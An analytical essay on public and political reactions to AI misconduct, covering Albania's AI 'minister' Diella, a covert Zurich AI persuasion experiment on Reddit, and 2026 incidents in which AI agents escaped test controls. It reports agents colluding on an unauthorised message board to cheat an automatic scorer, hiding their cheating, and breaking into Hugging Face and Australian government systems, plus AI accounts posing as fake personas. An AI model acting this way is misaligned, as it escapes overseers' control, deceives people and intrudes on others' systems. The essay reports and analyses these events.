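Edi Rama, Albania's prime minister since 2013, presented the AI Diella on 11 September 2025 and put it in charge of public procurement, the state's buying of goods and services. Many Albanians already knew it. According to Tirana Times' *Albania's AI Minister Diella Sued by Actor Over Image Use* (2026), it had the same face and voice when it was an assistant on e-Albania, the government's services website. Rama's reasoning, according to a report by the Spanish newspaper *El País* that the Romanian broadcaster Digi24 relayed in February 2026, is that Albania is a nation of cousins, where everyone knows somebody and officials find it hard to treat all bidders alike, while software has no relatives to favour.

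Diella's title was much grander than its job. Telegrafi's *“The New York Times” për Diellën* summarises an American report from January 2026, when Diella was helping people apply online for state services. Next, it was to judge bids for public contracts under the supervision of auditors. Rama also said that the government was not handing it final decisions. An Albanian who worried about what Diella might do next had little evidence to support that worry, so her q in the coordination game would have been low.

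Democratic Party politicians objected from the start, asking whom the police would arrest if the minister made a mistake or helped a fraud, and whether it would be the programmer. When the avatar gave a speech on a screen in parliament, opposition lawmakers accused the government of turning the chamber into a stage for marketing. In the speech, Diella claimed to have no relatives to favour and called its loyalty "mathematical". The following month, at a conference in Berlin, Rama half joked that Diella was his daughter and very loyal to her father.

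In December 2025 a special anti-corruption prosecutor put two of the people who built the AI, the director of the state's information agency and her deputy, under house arrest. The allegations range from rigging tenders to abducting a technology entrepreneur to make him withdraw from a bid. Prosecutors had not formally charged the two officials by January, and Rama said that everyone should wait and see. According to *El País*, Albanian scepticism about AI then turned into indignation.

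Critics of Diella directed their indignation at the humans behind it. Sula (2026), in *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption*, called Diella a smokescreen for embezzlement. Gazment Bardhi, who leads the Democratic Party's lawmakers, called it pure propaganda and asked whether its makers had ever meant to fight corruption. On 24 January several opposition parties held protests that ended with petrol bombs thrown at Rama's office, and the Democratic Party led two more in February to demand his resignation. By then prosecutors had accused the deputy prime minister of interfering in tenders, which she denies, so Diella was at most a small part of why people protested.

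Some of the distrust came from outside the parties. In January, Azmer Duleviç, an engineer and independent activist, carried a placard with the proverb that a fish rots from the head. But he too was accusing the leadership, and he said AI could be credible with clean data, impartial supervision and real political will. No Socialist politician seems to have broken with Rama over Diella, even after the arrests gave them a respectable reason to.

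### The actor whose face it used

Anila Bisha, an actor at Albania's National Theatre, had recorded hours of speech for the e-Albania assistant. NOA's *Aktorja Anila Bisha padit Këshillin e Ministrave dhe AKSHI-n për ‘Diellën’* (2026) quotes a television interview in which she said the prime minister's announcement had surprised her and she had taken it in good humour. People congratulated her on becoming a minister. Her contract covered only the assistant and expired at the end of 2025.

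By February 2026 the actress Anila Bisha was suing the government, the information agency and Rama. She asked the court to stop them using her image until it had decided the case, and to award her a million euros in damages. The government called the suit meaningless. On 23 February the court refused to suspend Diella. NOA's *Kërkoi 1 milion USD nga 'Diella' për përdorim imazhi* (2026) reports that it refused the damages too, but Radio Nacional's *Ankesa për Diellan, Gjykata rrëzon kërkesën e aktores Anila Bisha* mentions only the suspension, so the rest of the claim may still be open.

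Bisha described online harassment and unwanted attention in the street. "People who don't like the prime minister now hate me too," she said. She had lent the machine her face and voice but had no say in what it did. Roughly the same would happen to the nurse, except that Harbour's opponents would have much better reasons to blame her, since she had voted for the judges law.

Bisha also turned on the people who had used her as a proxy, and Harbour's opponents would badly want a human proxy to do the same. She did it for a personal reason and doesn't seem to have drawn any supporters away from Rama. She hadn't been elected, though, and had no office to lose.

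### What the Constitutional Court decided

Thirty-nine Democratic Party lawmakers challenged Diella's appointment in the Constitutional Court. Albanian Daily News' *Albania’s Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn ‘Diella’ Appointment* (2026) reports that they argued the president's decrees on the new government, which made Rama responsible for setting up and running a "virtual minister", had created a ministerial structure with no basis in the constitution or in law. The court rejected the request by a majority on 8 October 2026.

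The court decided mostly on procedural grounds and never ruled on the merits. According to 24 Orë's *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”* (2026), which describes the full reasoning published on 9 November, the judges held that the decrees addressed one person and laid down no general rule, so the court could not review them as the lawmakers wanted. The judges also held that the lawmakers had no standing to bring a dispute about powers that were not theirs.

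The Constitutional Court's majority held that Diella is a platform without legal personality and that the decrees had not made it a member of the cabinet. In its view, using a technical tool can't create, extend, transfer or replace a public power, and the official who holds the power always answers for what is done with the tool. Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026) adds that institutions must keep humans in oversight and be able to suspend a system if someone may have manipulated its data. Two judges dissented because they thought a minister has to be a natural person who carries political and legal responsibility, and that presenting software as a minister was more than a matter of image.

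The judges all seem to have accepted some version of the line "no AI may run the government", but they disagreed about whether giving software the title crossed it. Their agreement supports the idea that the line is easy to agree on. However, the majority's version would be little threat to Harbour, because it would only hold Harbour's ministers responsible for whatever they had signed. The dissent would help Harbour's opponents slightly more, because they could argue that the planner had in practice been doing the ministers' jobs, though they would still have to prove it to a court that Harbour had partly chosen.

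The government carried on. On 10 November, the day after the court published its reasoning, Rama said in Paris that he wanted public procurement done entirely with AI, according to the headline of 24 Orë's *Inteligjenca Artificiale do të jetë ndryshim loje* (2026). A week later, Diella presented a procurement reform in a video, according to 24 Orë's *Më pak burokraci* (2026).

### The Albanian protests that did cross party lines

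Albania did get a movement opposed to both main parties in 2026, but it formed in response to a planned luxury holiday resort linked to Donald Trump's daughter Ivanka and her husband Jared Kushner. Digital Journal's *Albanian PM rallies support as Trump-linked resort row festers* (2026), a story from the news agency AFP, describes large daily protests in June. Gândul's *Tensiuni în Parlamentul de la Tirana* recounts how the movement, which began in May, grew into a general protest against corruption. The demonstrators kept away from the parties, and their placards accused both Rama and Sali Berisha, the opposition leader.

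Students protested again in October. Radio Generation's *Albanian opposition lawmakers set flares in parliament, demand Prime Minister’s resignation* (2026) lists their complaints as alleged corruption, unemployment and poor education. Rama blamed foreign actors and accused Russia and Iran of spreading disinformation online, but governments under pressure make such accusations whether or not they are true.

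The resort united Albanians, but Diella, the AI minister, did not. A building on the coast is tangible and hard to undo, while Diella had so far done very little that people could feel. The resort also had rich foreign backers. But I think the more useful difference for Harbour's country is who took up each complaint first. The Democratic Party led the fight against Diella, so an Albanian who disliked both the avatar and Berisha would have had to join his side to say so. People could oppose the resort without joining a politician's side, because the protesters had refused to align with any. If Harbour's main rival were the first to publicize the leaked records, many people who were alarmed by them might stay at home.

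The avatar may have appeared briefly at those protests. In Telegrafi's *Bilanci njëvjeçar i Diellës*, a satirical column written in Diella's voice for its first anniversary, Diella complains that protesters projected its image onto the prime minister's office and made it announce its resignation. Satire is poor evidence that this happened. If it did, the protesters were using the avatar to mock Rama and were not much afraid of it.

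No published poll seems to have asked Albanians what they think of Diella. This is a serious gap, because the evidence of a party split comes from people who protested, sued or gave interviews, and would miss a Socialist voter who found Diella embarrassing but said nothing. In the available evidence, organised resistance followed party lines and was aimed at the prime minister. The AI's role was also public, and most people probably took it for a tool or a publicity stunt.

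### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

The Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView has almost four million users. People post an opinion, invite others to argue them out of it, and award a "delta" to a commenter who succeeds. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used AI accounts to post arguments there without telling anybody. According to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*, the accounts posted 1,783 comments and earned 137 deltas.

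According to their anonymous draft, *Can AI Change Your View?*, the researchers left out any post that needed knowledge of events after 2023 and randomly assigned the rest to one of three kinds of reply. For the personalised kind, one AI model read the poster's last hundred posts and comments and guessed the person's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics. Models then wrote sixteen possible replies, and another model picked the best in a knockout tournament. A researcher checked the winner, and an account posted it, typically after about 15 minutes.

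| Who wrote the reply | Share of comments that earned a delta |
|---|---|
| AI, personalised to the poster | 18% |
| AI, given only the post | 17% |
| AI, trained on the forum's successful comments | 9% |
| Human users | 3% |

These rates come from 478 posts. The researchers had answered 1,061 but dropped more than half because users had since deleted them. The AI's rate over all 1,783 comments is just under 8 percent. The human figure also includes quick replies, while each AI comment was chosen over fifteen others. The gap between 18 and 3 percent therefore overstates the AI's advantage. The AI probably was more persuasive than most users, since in the draft the personalised version ranks in the top 1 or 2 percent of individuals.

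The accounts lied about who they were, with different ones posing as a male survivor of sexual assault, a former surrogate mother, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. In their instructions to the model that profiled users, the researchers falsely said that those users had consented.

According to the draft, no user raised a concern that AI might have written the accounts' comments. The researchers had an interest in saying so, and a reader with doubts may have scrolled past. But the forum's users, who pick arguments apart for pleasure, had four months to find the accounts, and the moderators learned of the experiment only when the researchers told them after data collection had ended. Reddit said that it had not known either. Harbour's secret also came out only through an insider.

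### Whom the Reddit users blamed

The moderators told the forum about the secret experiment with AI-generated posts in an announcement that drew some 1,500 comments. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* reports that the moderators had complained to the university and asked it to block publication. The university replied that the risks were minimal and the findings important, and gave the lead researcher a formal warning. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist, called the experiment one of the worst violations of research ethics she had ever seen. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that Reddit's chief lawyer, Ben Lee, promised formal legal demands against the university and the team, and said that Reddit had banned the accounts. Within days of the announcement,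 the researchers decided not to publish.

All of these people blamed the researchers or the university, not OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta, which had made the models. The moderators even cited OpenAI as a good example, because it had tested persuasion on a downloaded copy of the forum and left its members alone. One moderator said the Zurich team had crossed a line by failing to ask first and by manipulating people instead of observing them. This fits the suggestion that people look for a human to hold responsible, and here the humans deserved the blame, since they had written the instructions.

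It is hard to say how much of the anger was an identity effect. A university that paid students to pose as rape survivors for four months would have faced an outcry too. But the forum had a rule against undisclosed AI, and some people clearly objected to the use of AI itself. One commenter on Retraction Watch's article wrote that strangers' arguments can change her mind only if she feels she is talking to a person, and that she would become unpersuadable if AI accounts were common. Another asked why it mattered who wrote the words if they had worked. A third thought most of Reddit was already bots.

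The exposure did succeed, though. It took less than a week to get from common knowledge to joint action, and I can see several reasons. The rule existed before the scandal, so nobody had to debate whether secret AI accounts were acceptable. The moderators had the standing to speak for the forum, and everyone read the same post. Most importantly, people, including those who had awarded the 137 deltas, could condemn the accounts without giving up anything they valued. The accounts had argued for many different positions, so no camp had gained from them, and nobody relied on them for a service such as hospital care.

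We don't know whether those people changed their minds back. That would have been the most interesting thing to ask, because it resembles the question of whether a Harbour voter would still want the hospital programme after learning who designed it. One sceptical Retraction Watch reader thought that posters give deltas for a good argument rather than a real change of mind, and that deltas rarely carry over into real life.

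### Followers, users and advocates

Because Reddit banned the accounts, we also can't know whether people would have kept listening to them. The same difficulty affects AI-made influencers, invented people with generated faces who post on social media, sometimes about politics. No study seems to have compared an account's followers before and after an exposure, though the loss should be easy to count, and the evidence is lost if the platform deletes the account. Humans usually run these accounts too, so the deception is an ordinary one carried out with new tools. The experiments on labels give some reason to expect that many followers would stay, but following or leaving an account takes only a click.

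OpenAI's GPT-4o was one of the models that wrote the Reddit comments. A few months later, in August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Users campaigned online to keep it, some because it suited their work and others because they said they had lost something like a friend. Within days the company restored it for paying subscribers. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT again in February 2026, it said that only 0.1 percent of users were still choosing it each day.

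These people knew they were talking to a machine, so there was nothing to expose. They resemble the "believers" of the April Fools' post, who care about the AI itself. They also blamed humans, in this case the company that took the AI away. And 0.1 percent of hundreds of millions of users is several hundred thousand people, enough to cause trouble if they were determined.

Most people who campaigned to get a familiar chatbot back surely didn't want it in government, and complaining on social media or cancelling a subscription is a small sacrifice. The campaign is evidence that an AI can win real affection from strangers without planning to, and that those strangers can organise quickly. Nobody has measured how many of them would break a law for it or vote against their own party.

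A few people have gone further and set up groups to speak for chatbots. One is the United Foundation of AI Rights, a tiny fringe organisation that a Texas businessman founded with a chatbot he calls Maya. It campaigns against deleting AI systems and counts chatbots among its leaders. Its demands don't conflict with a ban on AI in government, since a person could want a system both preserved and kept out of office.

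In Harbour's country the two would probably be confused. The obvious demand after the exposure would be to switch the planner off, and a group like this would call that a killing. Harbour's ministers might find that argument useful even if they had never believed it. Promising to archive the planner, as one LessWrong commenter suggested for old models, might avoid the dispute.

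## Reactions to AI agents that acted on their own in 2026

People wrote the instructions for the AI accounts on Reddit, and Albania's prime minister decided what Diella's job would be. In the second half of 2026, by contrast, the public learned that AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, had broken into outside organisations' computers without being told to. This is the closest there has been to a real test of the hopeful view, because machines had acted against people's wishes and the companies that built them admitted it. But it is a mild test, because the agents governed nobody and voters could condemn them without giving anything up.

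### What the agents did

In July OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet, then broke into parts of OpenAI's own network and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and data for AI developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI announced five days later that its models were responsible.

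*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises what two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, found when they studied the agents' records. About 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat on the test, and about 700 joined the attack, most often to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. The investigators took no payment, but they relied on records that OpenAI supplied, nearly all from a single week, and their agreement with the company excluded the question of how well its safeguards had worked.

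In June an OpenAI agent assigned to collect public health data entered three Australian government websites. It also got into private files containing general data about Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. OpenAI noticed in August and told the government in September, through a public email inbox. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week earlier.

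OpenAI's agents had reached at least five Australian government sites, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Worldwide, the company had notified over 100 organisations of incidents. Anthropic's agents had also hacked other organisations' websites, though Anthropic told the inquiry it knew of no case involving the Australian government. The Decoder reports that METR had documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies.

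Discovery depended heavily on the companies themselves. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed with Australian lawmakers that the Medicare breach might have gone unnoticed if OpenAI had not reported it. OpenAI was slow even though it had the records. One of its teams saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet in late May, but the leaders who handled a security incident in early July did not realise the board existed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) focuses on these missed warnings. Harbour's planner would be harder to catch, because its maker might not be looking for it or might prefer not to report it.

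Once the news was out, nobody seriously disputed that the AI agents had acted on their own. OpenAI (2026) first announced a "security incident during model evaluation", but by late August it was describing a "warning shot" and actions "that no human directed". Romania's voters never got an admission like this. It is unclear how many ordinary voters had heard the news or thought their neighbours had.

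### What companies and governments did next

AI companies acted first. OpenAI locked away the model mainly responsible, delayed training runs for its most advanced models and put more computing power into monitoring its agents. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry to pace its development of AI, and AI company employees published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier".

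A company can pause its own training without waiting for anyone else, so it doesn't face the problem that keeps a Harbour voter at home. But it faces a similar problem with its competitors, because a company that pauses alone may lose its lead. This gives companies a reason to ask governments for rules. According to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), many AI leaders said in the autumn that governments could play a crucial role in supervising development, though it was unclear how much oversight the companies would accept.

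The US Senate moved more slowly. Reuters' *OpenAI Faces US Senate Probe into Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the Republican senator Josh Hawley wrote to Altman on 9 September. This was fifty days after OpenAI's first disclosure. ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach* (2026) describes separate inquiries from Republicans and Democrats. By the end of the month, the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, had confirmed it was investigating the industry.

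Hawley's subcommittee held a hearing on "rogue AI" on 30 September. Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, reports that Altman declined an invitation to testify. The senators agreed that the incident was serious but disagreed about China, and not along party lines. Gary Peters, a Democrat, and Joni Ernst, a Republican, both worried that slowing down would help China. Ruben Gallego, another Democrat, doubted that China would let AI agents run loose when it restricts the internet so severely. Arguments about China also appear in *AI 2027*.

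President Trump refused to "stifle" AI. At the end of September he and six technology executives, including Altman and Amodei, signed a voluntary accord under which internal and external auditors would assess safety. The accord leaves room for later regulation, and AP reports that Trump has encouraged "self-policing".

On 4 December, more than four months after OpenAI's disclosure, AP found several bills circulating in Congress, some with sponsors from both parties, but no clear consensus on what a final law should contain. Some lawmakers wanted independent evaluations or compulsory incident reporting. Others wanted companies to keep a "kill switch" for their systems. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human intelligence. Irreplaceable, a new campaign group modelled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s, wanted to halt all development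 of the most advanced systems.

Part of the new urgency came from other news. AP reports that concern in Congress grew that week after hearings about the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia and the security of its technology. CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack* reports that Maggie Hassan, who will chair the Senate's homeland security committee, plans hearings in January on a different danger, the misuse of AI by people. Government investigators posing as would-be attackers had got four widely used chatbots to produce plans for terrorist attacks. Such misuse may be easier for a senator to explain than agents cheating on a test.

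Australia's parties agreed faster. Parliament had already set up a committee on AI in August. On 12 October its Labor chair, Jo Briskey, and its Liberal deputy chair, Jonno Duniam, wrote jointly to Prime Minister Anthony Albanese to ask him to place independent experts inside leading AI companies, according to UA.News' *Australian committee recommends oversight of AI companies*. Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) reports that they also wanted security agencies to get early access to new models from any company that trains them in Australia.

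On 10 November, about two months after learning of the breach, the government accepted all eighteen recommendations of its review. It promised mandatory standards and a regulator that could impose penalties. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) gives a more cautious account. It quotes a recommendation that the government should "consider" compulsory reporting, and notes that the recommendations were released without the review's findings. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes delays and worries among officials in Canberra.

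Australian politicians may have acted together because the agents had got into their own government's files, and because the company was foreign, so neither party was defending an Australian one. The company's being foreign fits the surveys in which Americans judged interference partly by which country it came from. It may also have helped that the committee already existed and had members from both sides. The same committee supported investment in data centres, and Marles argued that the country could not run away from the technology, so the politicians were not united against AI itself.

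### Whom people blamed

Bot Mutiny quotes Albanese's media release, which described "a rogue AI agent" that "had infiltrated government websites". That wording puts the blame on the AI, but his government's remedies apply to companies. These include a possible criminal offence of failing to prevent an AI from breaking the law. The home affairs minister, Tony Burke, compared the companies' excuse to not knowing that a gun was loaded.

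American politicians also blamed the maker. *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (Kapko, 2026) reports that Senator Hawley called decisions by OpenAI's leadership "reckless". At the hearing, he wanted the ordinary rule that whoever breaks something pays for it to apply. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a campaign group, had sued OpenAI in California the day before, asking the court to bar the company and its agents from other people's computers. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit" but acknowledged that the breach was serious.

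Blaming the maker is sensible, since a fine has no effect on software. But it also makes the news familiar, because people have been angry with careless companies before and know the usual remedies are an apology, an inquiry and perhaps a fine. The hopeful view, that people would unite against the AI, depends on them focusing on the AI itself, but in 2026 most of the official response treated the AI as a dangerous product.

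The agents' apparent lack of malice probably helped to keep anger low. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's account, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Greenblatt found that the agents only rarely seemed to want to deceive people. Chris Painter, METR's president, told the Senate that agents had spent days trying to hide their cheating. The two accounts are compatible, because an agent can hide its cheating without meaning harm. The mild reaction fits the experiments on hiring algorithms, but people might be angrier at Harbour's planner if its records showed it clinging to power.

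Australian police had opened no investigation into the hack because nobody had formally reported a crime. HeadTopics reports that the agent broke no current law, and that Albanese called the hack minor. Police might well have questioned a human contractor who deliberately went into the same private files. Paul Ohm, a law professor, told the Senate hearing that criminal laws traditionally depend on proving a person's intent, which is difficult when an autonomous system did the act. He suggested strict liability for the worst harms, which would make companies responsible for what their agents did whether or not anyone intended it.

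If this is an identity effect, it is a negative one. It would matter to Harbour's opponents, whose records reveal no crime.

### A movement older than the incidents

Americans from left and right were already campaigning together on AI when the agents made the news. In January about ninety activists, union officials, religious leaders and commentators met in New Orleans. They did not know who else would be there until they arrived, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *Progressive activists and MAGA figures met in secret over AI fears*. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, helped organise the meeting and kept industry representatives out.

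The result was *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which the institute published in March. Future of Life Institute's *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (2026) presents it as part of a backlash against "Silicon Valley overreach". Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* reports that the declaration has thirty-four principles, including a ban on legal personhood for AI systems and criminal liability for executives whose products cause serious harm. The signatories include the conservative broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, a teachers' union, the actors' union, and Ralph Nader, who has run for president from the left.

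The declaration puts "keeping humans in charge" first among its five themes. People who disagree about almost everything else agreed on that principle months before any agent had broken into anything. This is good evidence that both sides can agree on human control, and it meant campaigners already had the declaration to use when the news came. Its endorsers include Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, the group that sued OpenAI.

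But the campaign's opponents were human from the beginning. *Pro Human Declaration*, a petition page seeking a million supporters, opens by accusing Elon Musk and Sam Altman of infiltrating government to keep AI unregulated. The Pro-Human AI Coalition, an alliance of more than fifty organisations, says "a handful of corporations" is deciding everyone's future. By mid-September, millions of people had supported a demand for human control, according to the headline of Scripps News' *Millions back demand for human control of AI as safety debate intensifies* (2026). The incidents may have brought in some of these supporters, but signing a petition takes very little effort.

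Humans First, a smaller group, shows how hard it is to keep such an alliance together. It began as a bipartisan project, but in April it made Amy Kremer, a longtime Republican activist, its chair and announced that it would focus on conservatives. Its progressive staff left to form their own organisation. The Dossier, a hostile newsletter, called the original bipartisanship a "pretense" and said donors on the left had built the group.

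The quarrel grew when the group organised protests against data centres in July. Townhall's *There's a Hidden Left-Wing Network Powering the 'Conservative' Rebellion* (2026), a conservative commentary, relays reports by Fox News and NBC News that the group's first listed employees worked for the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, and that the centre had lent the group money to start. A local Green Party chapter helped organise one of the protests. Fox's footage of five other protests showed small crowds.

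A true report about who lent a group money doesn't prove that its members are insincere. A conservative who dislikes data centres doesn't stop disliking them because a Green Party member organised the march. The accusation can still work by convincing conservatives that the people beside them are really from the other side, which lowers r in the coordination game. Harbour's supporters would surely make the same accusation against any movement opposing the planner, and they would look for its donors.

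The main day of protest was 18 July, three days before OpenAI said that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. The low turnout is therefore not evidence of how people reacted to the incident, though it suggests that the movement could bring out fewer protesters than its support on paper implied.

### AI in the midterm elections

Voters had a chance to respond at the congressional elections on 3 November, when the Democrats won control of both chambers. AI and technology companies had become a common subject of campaign advertisements. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counts 136 races in which campaigns paid for advertisements about holding technology companies to account, compared with two such advertisements from 2020 to 2024. Tech Oversight campaigns against the large technology companies and wants Democrats to keep using the message, so it has an interest in a high count.

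Most of these advertisements tied technology companies and data centres to the cost of living or to corruption in Washington. Some candidates warned about the dangers of AI, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face do not seem to have been a major theme. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, describe how a campaign against billionaires and data centres helped Democrats win even in Texas and South Carolina.

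AI companies and their investors were on both sides of the debate over AI regulation. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that AI-funded political groups spent $79 million on 68 congressional seats. Leading the Future, whose donors include OpenAI's president, wants light regulation, while Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that such groups changed tactics when they met a "bipartisan backlash".

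Most Republicans whom either network supported in the closest races lost. That includes Republicans backed by the network that wants more safeguards, so the general swing to the Democrats probably mattered more than the candidates' positions on AI. Higher spending didn't guarantee a win in the primaries either. Alex Bores, who helped write New York's AI safety law, lost a Democratic primary in which Public First spent about $15 million supporting him and Leading the Future spent more than $8 million opposing him. The winner had also campaigned on AI safety.

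Voters expressed their clearest views on data centres. Measures to restrict them appeared on 41 local ballots in ten states, and the industry won only one, in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*. Twenty-one of the measures were in Ohio, so the result is less national than it sounds. Some measures only required extra approval before building. How much AI mattered to the rest of the vote depends on the question asked.

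| Measure | Result | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Called AI and data centres the most important issue in their vote for Congress (October poll) | Under 1% | Cato Institute |
| Rank of AI and data centres among issues (Gallup) | 10th of 11 | Cato Institute |
| Called data centres "crucial" to their vote (NBC exit poll) | 23% | Nazzaro and Frazin |
| Called them a "major" factor (NBC exit poll) | 33% | Nazzaro and Frazin |
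| Would oppose a new data centre in their community (NBC exit poll) | 76% | Nazzaro and Frazin |

The Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* uses the low figures to argue that AI was not a defining issue. The institute is libertarian and opposes most AI regulation, but its point is fair. A voter asked about data centres can call them a major factor and still have voted mainly on prices. Nazzaro and Frazin, in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, point out that the buildings are among the few tangible signs of AI, and quote a campaigner who thinks they stand for fears about jobs, energy prices and corruption.

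CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* reports exit polls in which most Republicans, like voters on the other side, opposed a new data centre near them but still voted predominantly for Republican candidates. A Harbour voter could likewise agree with the planner and the nurse about an issue and stay with their own party. However, nobody had told these Republicans that an AI controlled their party, which would be a much better reason to leave it.

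The local ballots removed this difficulty, because a Republican in Ohio could vote against a data centre without voting for a Democrat. Harbour's opponents could do the same if the constitution allowed a referendum on the planner alone, since party members could then reject it and keep their party. Many of them won't remove the planner if they also have to remove the nurse.

Texas Governor Greg Abbott and Attorney General Ken Paxton, both Republicans, changed their positions as opposition to data centres grew. Abbott promised to stop issuing new permits. His opponent, Gina Hinojosa, called this a pause "in name only", and he lost, as Paxton did in his Senate race. We can't tell whether the change cost Abbott votes or saved some in a bad year for his party. But it shows that a leader who gives up an unpopular position late may get little credit for it. That might discourage the Harbour minister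 who hopes to survive by switching off the planner in front of the cameras.

PBS News predicts in *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) that the midterm results will lead to stricter rules. Those rules would mostly concern electricity, water and land, and would do little about agents that break into other people's systems, except by slowing construction of the data centers the agents run on.

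### Two ways to read a quiet autumn

The incidents led to hearings, a lawsuit, a voluntary accord, one government's promise of a regulator, and many conflicting proposals, but no general strike. The disagreement matters because most steps from exposure to resistance went fairly well. The news came out, the company confirmed it, and politicians from both parties judged it serious, but the Americans got stuck at joint action. Opponents of data centres had one demand, that none be built in their area, while opponents of runaway agents had half a dozen.

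One explanation for the muted public reaction is that the incidents were too small. A break-in at a company that most people had never heard of gives an ordinary voter little reason to raise q, her estimate of her own risk, so the coordination game predicts that she stays at home. If this explanation is right, even people who think a country would unite against Harbour's planner should have expected the reaction in 2026, and nobody can use it to predict how people would respond to a much larger incident.

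The other explanation is that countries respond to this sort of news with procedures. OpenAI apologised, published a report and promised better monitoring. Senators held a hearing, and the president announced an accord with auditors. Each step gave people a reason to think that somebody was handling the problem, as the oversight committee does in *AI 2027*. People may also have grown used to the news after more than 100 notifications from a single company. By the time they first heard that an AI had been advising a political party, they would already have heard many stories of AIs acting without permission and doing no harm.

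The little evidence available doesn't fit neatly with the first explanation alone, which implies that the response should grow with the harm. Australia's government promised a regulator after a breach that its prime minister called minor, while Congress had passed nothing after a much larger attack on an American company. Who owned the data, where the company came from, and whether a bipartisan committee was already meeting may have mattered as much as the damage. But this evidence is weak because it covers only two countries and a few months.

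The incidents may also have changed what people would do next time. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, told senators that these were warning shots and that the next time "we may not be so lucky". Phil Aroneanu, Irreplaceable's director, told AP that even people who want no limits on AI recognise that their position can't last, and that once it breaks it will "break dramatically". His campaign depends on this being true, but we would also expect a sudden change from the coordination game if people are privately alarmed and waiting for one another. From the outside, a country in that state looks the same as one where people don't much care.
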